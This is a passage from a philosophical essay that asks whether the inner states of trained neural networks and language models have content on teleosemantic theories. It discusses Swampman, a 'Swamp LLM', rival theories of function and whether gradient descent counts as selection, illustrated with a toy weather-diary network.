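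They also argue that a model's outputs would get their meaning from its inner states. A photocopy means what its author meant, but most of a model's sentences have no human author whose meaning they could share. On Grindrod's account, by contrast, outputs can be meaningful even if the states that produce them have no content about the world.

The comparison with uranium is a good reply to the objection that a network's states can't be about things it has never encountered. But it supports only the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, that a state carries information about the world, and not the second, that training selected the state for carrying that information. A tape recorder can also be a link in a chain of testimony without having beliefs about what it records.

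The human case differs because, on Millikan's theory, a student who reads about uranium already has mechanisms for forming true beliefs, shaped by evolution and earlier learning. The new belief derives its function from these mechanisms, as a chameleon's color does from the mechanism in its skin. For testimony to give content to a network's states in the same way, the network would already need mechanisms whose function is to form true beliefs.

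### Whether the functions of sentences pass to inner states

The functions of sentences may not provide what is missing. A parrot that has learned to say "It's raining" has copied an English sentence, and under Millikan's conditions the sentence may well keep its function. But we wouldn't conclude that anything in the parrot's brain represents rain.

Words and the network states that produce them persist for different reasons. English speakers kept the word "wet" because it helped hearers learn that something was wet, whereas gradient descent kept U because it helped predict the word. Similarly, a weather report's function is to inform readers, while the function of the press rollers that print it is to put ink on paper. Even if the rollers do this in order to inform readers, they don't represent the weather. U is a better candidate for representing the weather, because its activation varies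 with the rain. But if U has the function of tracking rain, that must be because of how training or people selected it, and not just because its output is an English word.

A better argument for inheritance treats the network as a reader. If indicative sentences have the function of producing true beliefs in readers, perhaps the states these sentences produce derive a function from them and are supposed to be true. Suppose a user tells a model that it is raining in Leeds, and the resulting activation leads the model to recommend an indoor activity. One could argue that the user's sentence gave this activation the function of matching the weather in Leeds.

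This requires the activation to be enough like a belief to count as the kind of state that such sentences are supposed to produce. The sentence forms also survived because of their effects on people, not on networks. People who write instructions for models tend to reuse wording that works, so some sentence forms may now be acquiring the function of producing accurate states in models. But this would be a new convention between people and models, and it would not explain how a model could have states about rain after pre-training alone.

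### Fiction, lies and errors

The novels, lies and mistakes in pre-training text aren't a serious problem for the claim that a model's outputs inherit functions, because people also learn language partly from stories and from speakers who are mistaken or dishonest. The indicative form keeps its function because enough of its uses give hearers true beliefs. Lying depends on this, because a liar needs hearers who are used to believing what people say. Novelists use the same form without wanting readers to believe the events happened, so a sentence a model produces for a story need not be false in the way a wrong answer is.

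This problem is more serious for inner states. If the reporter wrote "wet" on a dry day and the diary network predicts "wet", the network does exactly what pre-training rewards. But its output is false if we read it as an English report about the weather.

Suppose the reporter had instead written "wet" on dry days and "dry" on rainy ones. Readers who noticed would stop trusting the diary, and if everyone wrote this way, the two words would lose their present functions or swap them. The network would learn to predict the reversed words just as well, and gradient descent would strengthen whatever helped it do so. Text is a good guide to the world largely because people need true information, and pre-training benefits from this accuracy without enforcing it.

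## Functions without a selection history

The theories so far all base a thing's function on its history. A heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and the word "wet" has its function because of what it did for earlier speakers. Other philosophers think that a function depends on what a thing does now, or on what it would do in suitable conditions. If they are right, we might be able to work out what unit U is supposed to track without knowing anything about its training.

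### Swampman and the Swamp LLM

The usual argument for such theories starts with Swampman, an imaginary creature that Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. He presented it as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which appealed to history but not to functions. Particles in a swamp come together by pure coincidence to form an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd, but selection had no part in producing it. The standard theories therefore imply that its heart isn't for pumping blood and that it has no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this very hard to accept.

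Neander replied in 1991 that our intuitions about Swampman come from a habit of inferring functions from intricate structure. We have this habit because, in nature, anything as intricate as an eye results from a process like selection. It misleads us in the imaginary case of Swampman, where there was no such process. Millikan and Neander later added a comparison with water. In 1700 people could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, but since water is H₂O, there could be no such thing. If content depends partly on history, we likewise only seem to be able to imagine a Swampman with thoughts. Biology already has kinds that depend on history, such as species and offspring.

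Consciousness makes it harder to believe that Swampman has no states with content. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences depends only on the present state of their body. If so, Swampman could look at a sunset and something would seem red to him, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the body's present state. Neander argued instead that a creature could be conscious without having any states that are really about something.

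Papineau argues in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that the case is no objection at all, because teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, and Swampman doesn't exist. Peter Schulte objects that if a Swampman with thoughts is even possible, teleosemantics has not reduced content to selection. Papineau (2022) answers that selection histories are part of the nature of mental representation.

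Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for networks, which they call Swamp LLM. A developer sets a new model's weights at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the new model's states have no content. The model has never received any text, so at first nothing connects its states with the world. Without a training history, there is also no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes. But even a little training would begin to give its states functions.

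Ordinary copies of a trained model share the original's selection history. If a company copies a model onto a thousand servers, each copy has its weights because the original had them.

A coincidence like this is about as unlikely as Swampman for a large model, but it could happen with a very small network. Suppose a version of the diary network has six weights, each with 16 possible values. That makes 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible settings, and a computer drawing them at random would soon reach the trained one. So Papineau's point that Swampman doesn't exist helps less with networks. But the matching network would be a true Swamp network only if nobody had picked it out. If a programmer tested all 16.8 million settings and kept the one that predicted best, this would look a lot like selection.

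Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends the thought experiment by treating it as an illustration of scientific reasoning, comparable to a common kind of experiment. We could do something like this with networks by giving researchers the trained network and its Swamp twin without saying which was which. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both. Once the researchers knew the weights, knowing the history would not improve their predictions of what either network would do next, though this doesn't show that history is irrelevant to content.

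Lalor (1998) takes an intermediate position in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, arguing that Swampman's states acquire content, but only if the structures they depend on persist for a reason that gives those structures functions. A living brain might meet this requirement quickly, since it keeps changing in response to what works. A network with fixed weights would not meet it in the same way, because its weights stay the same whether or not they work.

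### Functions as present dispositions

A theory of function that doesn't appeal to selection history must still explain how something can have a function and fail to perform it. Cummins's causal-role functions have trouble with this, as the example of the heart with a hole in it showed. Some defenders of this approach reply that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a way that is statistically unusual for its kind. But this would rule out errors that happen most of the time, like the alarm calls of monkeys that nearly always mistake a cloud for an eagle.

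Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, add that the approach gives no principled way to choose which capacity of the whole system matters. A researcher explaining how the diary network predicts words would give U one role, and a researcher explaining how it answers questions about the weather might give it another. Whether U was wrong on a particular day would then depend on the researcher's interests.

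Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, propose a more specific condition. On their propensity theory, a part has a function if it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival. A propensity is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which can exist even if the glass never breaks. They imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On historical theories, nothing in that world would have a function yet, but Bigelow and Pargetter think hearts there would still be for pumping blood. Millikan counts them among the writers who assume that a theory of functions is an analysis of our ordinary concept. If it is instead a theory of what functions turn out to be, intuitions about imaginary worlds are weaker evidence.

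Bigelow and Pargetter also want functions to explain why traits survive. If having a function is just having been selected for some effect, a trait's function can't explain why it was selected. On their theory, a useful new trait has its function from the start and may survive because of it.

Their theory allows for some kinds of failure. It defines functions relative to a natural habitat, and an organ's habitat is the rest of a healthy body. So a kidney still has its function when other organs have failed, because it would help the animal if they were working. It is less clear how the theory can account for the function of a kidney that is itself too damaged to filter blood, since it no longer gives the animal any useful propensity. This matters less for U, whose errors need not come from damage. U's tendency to go up when it rains could be useful even if U sometimes went up on dry days.

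A more serious problem is that the theory counts too many effects as functions. Doctors use the sound of the heartbeat to diagnose illness, so the sound now helps people survive, but alerting doctors doesn't seem to be its function. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone. They suggest a more careful version of the theory might exclude such cases. Mossio and colleagues endorse a broader objection by Peter McLaughlin, that almost any effect of a trait would improve the chances of survival in some imaginable situation. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) argues that the theory fails to address the explanatory problem that historical theories were meant to solve.

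### Survival and use by people

These philosophers wrote their definitions mainly for organisms, so applying them to networks is an extrapolation. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a network's survival. A file of weights survives as long as nobody deletes it and the storage doesn't fail, whether or not the network works. Continued use is a better candidate, and Bigelow and Pargetter's remarks on artifacts support it. They suggest that something has a function if it has a propensity to be selected because of its effects, and that for artifacts, the people currently selecting them matter more than the original designer.

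Those people needn't know what each part does. Toolmakers may copy the shape of a hammer because hammers like it work well, without realizing that the shape balances the tool. Balancing the tool is still the shape's function. Similarly, a company could keep a network because it works well, even if no one knows that U exists.

Suppose a weather service uses the diary network to tell subscribers whether it rained, and keeps the network only while they are satisfied. The subscribers were outdoors on those days and would know whether the answers were right, so tracking rain would improve the network's chances of staying in use. If the service then sold the network to a publisher who wanted to predict how the diary's entries end, tracking the closing word would be more useful than tracking rain.

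If a state represents what it has the function of indicating, then on the propensity theory the sale could change what U represents without changing any of the network's weights. Bigelow and Pargetter could say that this would take time, because we don't immediately treat new surroundings as a creature's natural habitat. But they accept that a trait loses its function once it no longer helps. If the publisher decided to retire the network next month regardless of how well it performed, it is hard to see how U could keep any function.

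Historical theories can also allow functions to come from what people keep. Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things persist rather than others because of their effects. If a company has kept one network and discarded others because their answers were less accurate, the parts of the surviving network might have functions as a result. A historical theory requires the company to have already done this, whereas the propensity theory requires only that it would be likely to.

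### Functions as what would help

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, argues that historical theories of function are circular. On these theories, a heart's function depends on what other hearts did in the past, so we need a way to tell which things are hearts. Nanay thinks the most plausible way is by their function of pumping blood, but that function is what the theories were supposed to explain. Nanay concludes that we should define the function of a particular heart without referring to any others.

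On Nanay's modal theory, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because if it pumped, this would help. Swampman's heart has the same function. The theory of content is similar. A state M represents X if M's carrying information about X would contribute to the organism's fitness. More precisely, we compare possible situations other than the actual one:

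- in some, M carries information about X and this contributes to fitness;
- in others, M carries information about X but this does not contribute to fitness.

M represents X if some fairly realistic situations of the first kind are closer to how things actually are than any of the second kind. The words "fairly realistic" exclude far-fetched functions. If wiggling my ears killed approaching predators, it would help me survive, but that possibility is too remote to count.

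Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, objects that the modal theory gives some things too many functions and others too few. In a realistic situation, people might feed a nightingale because they liked its song, so the theory would wrongly count pleasing people as a function of the song. Suppose also that someone's retina and optic nerve are both damaged. In the closest situation where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so the response doesn't help. The theory implies that the retina has no function, but would have one if the nerve were healthy.

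Nanay responds to the first kind of case by saying that our explanatory interests determine which possibilities count. Artiga thinks this makes matters worse. If everyone's interests count, hearts might have a function for one person and not for another. If only scientists' interests count, the theory assumes what it should explain, since scientists are interested in certain effects largely because those effects are functions. And a theory meant to explain content in terms of functions can't make functions depend on people's interests, because those interests already have content.

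Applying Nanay's theory to a network again requires a substitute for fitness, such as continued use. The results would then be much like those of the propensity theory, with U representing the rain for the weather service and the closing word for the publisher. Artiga's retina case also has a counterpart in networks. If a developer deleted the connections from U to the rest of the network, making U track the rain better would no longer help anyone, so U would have no content on Nanay's theory, even if it responded to descriptions of rain as before.

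Nanay restricts the theory to states that directly guide action. To pick up a cup, for example, you have to represent its location, size and approximate weight. Nanay excludes beliefs and thoughts, and is not sure that they have the function of carrying information. The theory might cover the states that guide a robot's grip, but it would not cover any state in a language model that resembled a belief.

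The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other theories of content that use non-historical functions. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A network has no obvious goals of this kind. Like Nanay, Mark Bauer wants a standard that a part can fail to meet and that doesn't depend on the part's past. But he thinks Nanay's theory has serious problems of its own, and he appeals instead to the logic of mechanistic explanation, in which scientists explain what a mechanism does by how its parts work.

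### Systems that maintain themselves

Mossio and colleagues take the idea of survival more literally. A candle flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizing the wax and drawing in oxygen. They call this circular arrangement "organizational closure", and argue that it provides a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, because the system has to work in a certain way to continue existing.

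They don't think that the parts of a flame have functions, however, because they all contribute to the flame in a single, undifferentiated way. On their organizational theory, a part has a function if and only if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of a system;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the part; and
3. the system produces different parts or structures that contribute in different ways.

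A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the blood moving, the body produces and maintains it, and the body has many other organs that do different things. Like a historical theory, this account explains why the heart is there, but it does so by what the heart does for the body now. Swampman's heart would meet the first and third conditions immediately. His body did not originally produce it, but a living body constantly replaces its proteins, so the heart would soon meet the second condition too.

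One difficulty is that a stopped heart contributes nothing and so seems to fail the first condition. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, develop an account of malfunction that uses adaptive regulation, roughly an organism's ability to adjust its own working. Another difficulty is that reproductive organs help produce a new organism rather than maintain the one they belong to. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, extend the theory to such cases. But if the relevant system spans several generations, what a part's predecessors did seems to matter again, and the theory becomes less of an alternative to theories that appeal to history.

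Mossio and colleagues draw on Mark Bickhard's work on self-maintenance, and Bickhard has built an account of representation on similar ideas. On his account, a state represents by indicating what the organism could do next and what would result. A frog's state might indicate that flicking its tongue would lead to eating. This presupposes that the surroundings are suitable, and the state is false if they aren't. The frog can also discover the error itself if it flicks its tongue and gets nothing to eat.

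A deployed network with fixed weights doesn't maintain itself in this sense. An engineer could switch off the servers for a year and then restart the network with the same weights, whereas a flame or an animal can't stop for a year and resume. Nothing U does helps preserve its weights.

The network might instead be part of a larger system that does maintain itself. Subscribers pay the weather service for answers, the service pays for electricity and storage, and the running network gives subscribers a reason to keep paying. The service has other parts with different jobs, such as its billing department. This arrangement seems to meet the three conditions fairly well, though Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work. U would have the function of tracking rain if tracking rain kept subscribers paying. If subscribers mostly wanted to be told that their memories were right, U's function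 might be to track what they remembered.

But an oven thermometer helps to keep a bakery in business in much the same way, and we would normally say that it gets its function from the people who use it. U's content might also come from people. A comment on Abram Demski's forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes "original" content, which no other state with content brought about, from "intrinsic" content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If U's content depended on what subscribers wanted, it would not be original. It could still be intrinsic, because U can help keep the service going without anyone interpreting it or even knowing about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models' states have intrinsic content.

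Some agents come closer to maintaining themselves. A robot might have to find its charger before its battery runs out, and its weights might be stored in memory that goes blank when the power fails. Its states help it reach the charger, and reaching the charger preserves the weights that produce those states. This loop doesn't require learning. But a factory made the robot's parts, and the robot can't repair or replace them, so it meets the second condition only in part.

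An agent that also kept learning would meet this condition better, because its own activity would help to produce its weights as well as preserve them. Learning makes no difference in itself on the propensity theory or Nanay's theory, since on both a state's function depends only on what the state does or would do. On a historical theory, the agent gains new functions as it learns, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's remark about further training. Bickhard's account seems to require only that if the robot finds no charger where one should be, it can treat this as a failure and look elsewhere. An agent with fixed weights could do so without permanent learning, by keeping track of recent events in its activations.

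### Present optimization

Demski starts from the idea that something means what it has been optimized to reflect, and distinguishes two readings of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if a process such as evolution or gradient descent made it fit a goal. It is structurally optimized if assuming that it fits a goal lets us predict it well, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Swampman's thoughts would match the world about as well as Davidson's, so they are structurally optimized to reflect it and have content on the second reading. The same would be true of a Swamp LLM if its states matched the world as well as those of its trained twin.

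James Diacoumis objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, because a history of optimization no longer determines content; it is merely useful to describe Swampman as if he had such a history. Demski accepts that Diacoumis is probably right about the tradition, but thinks the proposal keeps what is valuable in it. Demski doesn't firmly choose between the two readings, and suggests that Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire a history as his brain adjusts them to his surroundings.

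Somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas will at some moment happen to form the pattern "1+1=2". Anyone who accepts the structural reading should probably accept the odd consequence that this pattern means something. One might object that we can't predict gas well by assuming that it is optimized to state truths, but Demski thinks this objection probably fails, because the assumption predicts that one patch of gas very well at that one moment.

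A more practical problem for networks is that we can't always tell from a good fit what a state is supposed to match. Suppose that, over 1,000 days, U is high on all 270 days when it rained and the reporter's closing word was "wet", on 20 of the 30 rainy days when it was "dry", on 10 of the 30 dry days when it was "wet", and on no others. U then matches the rain on 980 days and the closing word on 960. On the structural reading, it seems that U is supposed to match the rain, and so would be wrong on 20 days. But, as in the disjunction problem, "whatever makes U go up" fits all 1,000 days. To exclude it, we would have to prefer simpler goals, or goals that U would help achieve. Even then, the best fit could give the wrong answer for a state that was usually wrong, like the monkeys' alarm call.

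Diacoumis suggests that content requires one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it, whether or not optimization shaped them. This is a different way to give Swampman thoughts without giving meaning to the gas, because Swampman has such mechanisms and the gas doesn't. A Swamp LLM would have them too, since it has the same layers and connections as its trained twin. But Diacoumis concedes that without a history it may be unclear which user of a state determines its content. U might help a later unit predict the closing word and also help a subscriber find out whether it rained, and the present arrangement alone may not settle which of these is U's function.

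## Whether gradient descent is the right kind of selection

We can use historical theories to determine what U is for only if training is the right kind of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists generally accept that functions can come from natural selection or from "some other natural process of selection". Gradient descent produces parts that work well, but it may be too different from natural selection to count as such a process.

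### Three differences from natural selection

Natural selection works on a population of differing individuals, whereas training normally changes a single network. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is selective at all. Natural selection also involves copying, as when zebras pass their stripes on to their offspring. A weight has no offspring, and the training program replaces it with a slightly different number at each step. Finally, mutations occur whether or not they would help, while gradient descent calculates which small change would reduce the loss and makes it.

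Goldstein and Levinstein regard the last difference as the crucial one but deny that it matters. They describe training as artificial selection, in which weights that reduce error tend to remain, and say that a configuration of weights has the function of reducing the loss. They argue that there is an optimization process with a clear goal whether the changes are random or directed, and so there is a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of that goal.

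This argument would also give a function to a marble rolling into a bowl, because the marble moves in the direction that lowers its height. But a marble that sticks halfway down hasn't malfunctioned. Something has a selected function only if it is there because of what things like it do.

A better test of their conclusion is to imagine training the diary network by trial and error. A program changes the strength of U's connection to the output by a small random amount, runs the network through the diary, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. This is much more like mutation and selection than gradient descent is, but the connection would end up about as strong as gradient descent would make it. Under either method, the connection is that strong because this makes "wet" more likely on days when the reporter writes "wet". The main difference is that trial and error makes the harmful changes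 and then discards them, while gradient descent avoids most of them. It would be odd if whether U has a function depended on those discarded changes, so Goldstein and Levinstein are probably right that direction doesn't matter.

The remaining difference is that selected functions depend on effects that earlier items actually had, whereas a gradient measures the effect that slightly changing a weight would have. If U starts with no connection to the output, the first step may create one before U has helped to predict anything. U would then have no past effects that could give it a function until later in training.

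### What training does to unit U

Suppose U passes its activation h to the output through a weight w, and the network gives "wet" the probability

p = σ(wh + b)

where b stands for everything else that affects the output. Let y be 1 if the reporter wrote "wet" and 0 if the reporter wrote "dry". The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then

(p − y)h

and each training step subtracts a small multiple of this from w.

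To keep the arithmetic simple, let h be 1 when U is high and 0 when it is low. At first the network gives "wet" a probability of 0.3 every day. When U is high, the gradient is −0.7 if the word is "wet", so w goes up, and 0.3 if the word is "dry", so w goes down. When U is low, w doesn't change.

Suppose U happens to be high on exactly the 300 rainy days. The reporter wrote "wet" on 270 of them and "dry" on 30, so the net upward push on w at the start is 270 × 0.7 − 30 × 0.3 = 180, in units of the step size. As w grows, p rises on the rainy days, which makes the upward pushes smaller and the downward ones larger. They balance when p reaches 0.9, since 270 × 0.1 and 30 × 0.9 are both 27. After that w stays roughly the same, and if something reduced it, further training would bring it back up.

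Training also changes what U responds to. Suppose a mention of puddles in the notes adds to U's input through another weight, v. The gradient for v is

(p − y) × w × s × x

where x is 1 if the notes mention puddles and 0 otherwise, and s is how much h changes with a small change in U's input. Because w is one of the factors, training adjusts U's response to puddles only to the extent that U affects the output. So U comes to respond to the notes as it does because of what U does for prediction. This is the kind of explanation that theories of selected functions require.

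These formulas represent the day's outcome only by y, the word the reporter wrote. If it rained and the reporter wrote "dry", a high U pushes w down, just as it would if the day had been dry. So training doesn't favor matching the rain as such.

U's function may still have something to do with rain. A biologist could calculate how fast a gene spreads among frogs from the number of offspring left by frogs with and without it. Flies don't appear in this calculation either, but they help explain why some frogs left more offspring. Similarly, rain may help explain why U tends to be high when the word is "wet". However, a fly nourishes the frog directly, whereas rain affects the loss only through what the reporter writes.

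### Retention without copying

Millikan's theory ties functions to copying. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* drops that requirement and defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than other traits in a population.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things, another responds to blue things, and both connect to a third that makes the rat eat. Only eating the red things brings a reward, so the first connection survives and the second disappears. They conclude that the surviving connection has the function of making the rat eat. Its activity represents something edible, or something red if Neander is right. U's connection to the output looks similar.

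Garson requires a population because of an objection about rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but withstanding erosion isn't the function of that hardness, and a rock that erodes hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach don't form a population, because they don't affect how long the others last. Critics then described rocks that do affect one another, such as rocks grinding together in a tumbler. Garson now adds that the members of a population must be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, as animals at a pool of water do and rocks in a tumbler don't.

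The units in a layer of a network are of the same type, and their common resource might be the prediction error, p − y. If another unit has already raised p to 0.9 on a "wet" day, the error is −0.1 instead of −0.7, and U's connection grows only a seventh as much. Units can also cooperate, for instance when two together predict something that neither could alone, and Garson allows for this as well as competition.

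However, animals need water to survive, whereas a weight can persist without errors. The exception is when developers use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.1% of a weight and nothing rebuilds it, the weight falls to about 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. U's connection then lasts only if the remaining errors keep rebuilding it. So whether U belongs to a population in Garson's sense might depend on whether the developers turned on weight decay, and it would be strange for U's function to depend on that.

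Some philosophers reject Garson's approach. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement of reproduction and argues that the generalized theory still lacks a workable notion of a population. Bourrat (2021) thinks Garson's choice of notion is arbitrary, and asks why we shouldn't accept that rocks have an uninteresting kind of function. If we did, trained networks would easily count as having functions too, but having a function would mean much less.

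Millikan's theory might cover training in another way. Brandon Conley argues that a connection in the brain can derive its function from the evolved mechanism that keeps some connections and removes others. Networks have no such evolved mechanism, but people copy the programs that train them, and developers have kept using gradient descent because it produces networks that do well at their training tasks. By Millikan's standards, the training program therefore has a function, and U could derive one from it, as the chameleon's color does from the mechanism in its skin, even if the units don't form a population. But the program's function is very general, since it is supposed to reduce whatever loss a developer chooses, so U's derived function might be no more specific than helping to predict the closing word.

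### Prediction compared with reward

Garson and Papineau contrast the rat's learning with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Hebbian learning doesn't depend on the effects of the connections, so in their view it isn't selection, and the connections it produces have only derived functions. Leaving out the step size, we can compare simple versions of three learning rules:

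| Kind of learning | Change in w |
|---|---|
| Hebbian | yh |
| Prediction | (y − p)h |
| Reinforcement | r(a − p)h |

Under the Hebbian rule, w grows whenever U is high and the word is "wet", regardless of what the network predicted. The prediction rule also contains p, which depends partly on U, so U's effect on the output influences whether w changes. Training by prediction therefore has the kind of feedback that Hebbian learning lacks.

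In the reinforcement rule, a is 1 if the network answers "wet" and 0 if it answers "dry", and r is the reward. Suppose it rained, U is high and p is 0.3. A judge who was outdoors gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The network answers "wet" on 30% of its attempts, and each time w goes up by 0.7. On the other attempts w stays the same, so the average change is 0.21.

This is closer to natural selection in two ways. The answers vary at random, and the network tries them before training makes the successful ones more likely. The two answers also share a total probability of 1, so one becomes more likely only if the other becomes less likely. This total seems a better example of a common resource than the prediction error, though the network's tendencies to give certain answers compete for it, rather than its units. Garson already counts such tendencies as having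 functions. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry is better at attracting its father's attention.

Reinforcement learning also fits Dretske's account better than pre-training does, because the reward depends on the network's output, just as Dretske's rat has to press the lever to get its food. In pre-training, the program supplies the actual word whatever the network predicts. Shea's account is easier to apply to both, because it requires that feedback stabilize an output. The diary network's probability of 0.9 on rainy days is stable because training would restore it after a small disturbance.

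Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics assumes too much to explain how a system first comes to represent anything. A history of selection can give a state content only if the system already uses the state in an organized way, and Dretske's account of learning assumes the same kind of organization. The formulas for U partly answer this objection, because training can start from random weights, and what U responds to and how it affects the output then develop together. But Wu could reply that this explains only how a network encodes statistics, not how it comes to use a state for what the state is about.

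Garson and Papineau's discussion of addiction is relevant to whether training can confer functions without help from evolution. Some drugs cause the brain to release dopamine, which normally reinforces behavior that leads to biological rewards such as food. Garson and Papineau think the resulting drug-seeking has the function of obtaining the drug, although the brain didn't evolve for this. If so, a selection process can confer functions that don't derive from an evolved purpose. They add that ordinary learning also selects for dopamine release itself, which usually favors the same behavior as selecting for real rewards. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning would always select for getting the reward, as well as for whatever the developers meant the reward to measure.

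### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls can fall through the holes to the bottom, and these all happen to be green. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because their size lets them through. An effect counts as a selected function only if there was selection for it.

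After training, a network can have units that carry information that training never selected for. Suppose the notes give the day of the week, and unit V's activation is high on Sundays because of its random starting weights. If Sundays are no wetter than other days, the errors on Sundays average out to zero, and so do the resulting changes to V's outgoing weight. V's activation may still be high on Sundays after training, so a probe could use it to detect them. But V doesn't have the function of tracking Sundays, because tracking them never helped the network.

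U helps the network, but training may not have selected for matching the rain. On the 30 rainy days when the reporter wrote "dry", a high U increases the loss. A unit that matched the word on all 1,000 days would reduce the loss more than one that matched the rain. This suggests that training selected for matching the word, and that matching the rain is a by-product, like being green. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* raises a similar possibility for the structural correspondences between networks and the world.

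The comparison with the toy isn't perfect, however, because being green doesn't make a ball small, whereas rain is the main reason the reporter writes "wet". Sober's distinction clearly rules out Sundays as what V is for, but it is less clear that it rules out the rain as what U is for.

### What designers' intentions can reach

People's choices are another possible source of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that trained models undergo the relevant kind of selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because building them involves many choices of design and implementation. They cite earlier work by Artiga and by Coelho Mollo. Developers choose the training text, the arrangement of the layers, the loss and which trained networks to keep. These choices could well give the whole network the function of predicting words, but nobody chose U.

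Garson points out that teleosemantics can't explain content by appealing to intentions without circularity, since intentions already have content. This is less of a problem for networks than for people, because we could first explain the content of people's intentions by evolution and learning, and then use those intentions to explain the content of networks. Garson also notes that mental states can play a part in a selection process, as in sexual selection, without the resulting functions consisting in what anyone thinks. The same would be true when a company keeps only its more accurate networks.

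In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources of purpose for an AI system: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They suggest asking which source would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge, but don't choose one themselves. Garson would presumably object that a thing's purpose shouldn't depend on what is useful to its interpreters.

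Cappelen and Dever also describe how a designer can lose track of what a system detects. A programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default on bank loans, then trains it to minimize the money lost. The system comes to detect costly defaults, even if it now makes more mistakes about defaults in general. Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise, but the programmer no longer knows what the system is detecting in loan applications.

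One could say that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Cappelen and Dever compare this with asking a successful human adviser how to choose loans and being told only to choose the ones that are good for the bank. The adviser must be looking for some other feature of the applications, and the bank's financial health is only why the adviser looks for it.

Similarly, U may be there because it reduces the loss, and still track something other than loss reduction. The developer of the diary network wanted it to predict the closing word, but we can't infer from this whether U tracks wet streets, rain or the reporter's habits. To find out, we would have to know which of these explains U's past successes, and the developer may not know that.

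## Whether states learned from text are about text or the world

Rain affects pre-training only through what people write, but a state that goes up when it rains helps a great deal to predict the word "wet". Training may have selected such a state for tracking the rain or for tracking the word. In the weather diary the two agree on 940 days out of 1,000, so we need to work out which kind of tracking improves prediction on the other 60.

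### When prediction favors the fact

As we saw, a unit that tracks the rain perfectly cuts the diary network's average loss from about 0.61 to about 0.22. The lower figure is an average over rainy and dry days:

loss = 0.3 × H(0.9) + 0.7 × H(0.043) ≈ 0.3 × 0.325 + 0.7 × 0.177 ≈ 0.22

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is the average loss when "wet" is the next word with probability p and the network gives it exactly that probability.

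Whether the loss can fall further depends on the reporter's errors. If they are random, so that nothing in the notes shows which days they will fall on, no network can do better than 0.22 on new entries. In that case, a unit that tracks the rain and a unit that tracks the best available forecast of the word will be high on the same days, and training on the loss will not favor either one.

Now suppose the reporter initials the notes on exactly the 60 days when the closing word is wrong. A network that uses the initials can predict every word, which brings the loss to 0. (If the initials appeared only on the 30 rainy days that the reporter called "dry", the loss could fall to about 0.12.) Keeping track of the reporter now improves prediction. But the network may still track the rain, because one way to get every word right is to work out whether it rained and then reverse the answer if the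 notes are initialed.

Few writers mark their mistakes, but many mistakes are still predictable. A reporter who mistakes water from a burst pipe for rain will mention wet streets in the notes and then record the weather as "wet". In such cases a network predicts the text best by predicting the writer's error.

Matching a fact helps prediction more than matching a report of it when later text depends directly on the fact. Suppose it rained on Monday, but the reporter wrote "dry", and Tuesday's notes mention flooded cellars. A state that matches Monday's rain is more useful for predicting Tuesday's notes than one that matches the reporter's word. So training on prediction should favor states that match a fact over states that match any single report of it when many passages reflect the fact and their writers didn't simply copy one another.

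### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a correspondence between inner states and the world gives those states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. This involves two requirements:

- Later processing has to be sensitive to the inner structure. Neurons differ slightly in color, and someone could find a mapping from their hues to things outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the hues.
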